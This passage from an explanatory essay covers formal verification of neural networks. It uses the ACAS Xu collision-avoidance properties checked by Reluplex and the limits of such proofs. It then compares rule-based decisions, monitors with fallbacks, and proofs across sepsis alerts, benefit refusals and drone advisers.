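One requirement was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The researchers translated this into numbers, including a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and minimum speeds for both aircraft. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which they applied it. Another requirement was that one network should repeat its last advice or report no conflict when that advice had been a gentle left turn and the two aircraft were far apart in height. Reluplex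 found a case where it did neither. Some other checks ran out of time.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. The best tools now settle most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds and can handle some image networks with millions of parameters. For images, though, they usually prove only limited properties, such as that no tiny change in the brightness of one photograph will alter its label. An engineer cannot easily turn "the picture contains a runway" into limits on pixel values. These tools are far from able to verify an entire large language model.

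A proof about a neural network applies to a mathematical model of the network. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can produce wrong outputs for inputs that a verifier had declared safe. Certifiers therefore still need evidence about the installed software.

Anyone with the right tool can check the stated property, the range of inputs and the proof, but the proof covers only that property within that range. At 1,850 feet, the property about oncoming aircraft no longer applies. At 1,600 feet, it rules out "clear of conflict" but does not explain why the network advised a right turn instead of a left one. It also does not establish that the drone will avoid a collision, because that depends on a series of instructions and on how both aircraft move.

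Proofs could also be useful for medical networks that use a few dozen numbers from a patient's record. A verifier run on two joined copies of the pneumonia network might have determined whether asthma ever lowered the predicted risk when everything else stayed the same, but only if someone had thought to check asthma.

### Matching the arrangement to the check

A doctor who reviews a recommendation before acting needs something to check against the patient's condition. A person who has lost a benefit is entitled to the reasons for the decision. A certifier needs evidence of how the system will behave in cases that have not happened yet. The table applies the three arrangements to an example of each of these situations.

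| | Network reads, rules decide | Monitor and fallback | Proof over a range of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Shows which readings and notes triggered the alert | Raises an alarm from basic vital signs if the network stays silent | Can show that a worse blood result never lowers the risk score |
| Benefit refusal | Gives the facts, the rules and the calculation | Can send refusals close to the income limit to an official | Can show that the network never refuses anyone in a stated group |
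| Collision-avoidance adviser | Adds little, because the inputs are already numbers | Takes over if the aircraft leaves the tested conditions or gets too close to another | Can exclude certain dangerous advice in stated situations |

The benefit refusal is the clearest match. If the network only reads and the rules decide, the agency can write its notice from the actual calculation. The San Diego notice stated that the person's income was above the limit. If it had also listed the two payments and the limit, the person could have spotted a wrong figure without knowing any law. A proof that the network never refuses anyone below the limit would reassure the agency, but it would not show a person that the network had misread their income.

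Combining a language model with explicit legal rules works only if the law separates the facts from the judgement. If the law requires an applicant to be of "good character", a language model that reads the file and classifies the applicant's character as good or bad has already made the decision, and the written rule adds almost nothing.

If a neural model reads the patient's record and explicit rules trigger the sepsis alert, a doctor can quickly confirm the inputs, such as a blood pressure or a note about a suspected infection. But the FDA doubts that doctors have time to review the basis of such an alert, so the hospital would also have to test before deployment how often the model misreads notes and how many patients the whole system misses. A backup alarm could catch some of those patients, but it would also add false alerts to a ward where doctors already dismiss many. The readable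 rules would mainly help whoever reviews the missed cases afterwards.

Engineers must do nearly all the checking of the collision-avoidance adviser before it flies, because neither a pilot nor a drone can wait for a review. A proof and a monitor work well together here, because engineers can prove that the network avoids certain dangerous advice within a stated range, and the monitor can switch to the original table or a simple manoeuvre outside it. They would still need to simulate complete encounters and test the installed software. This combination is not yet a route to approval in Europe, because EASA's initial limits exclude neural components at level B, the usual level for collision-avoidance computers.
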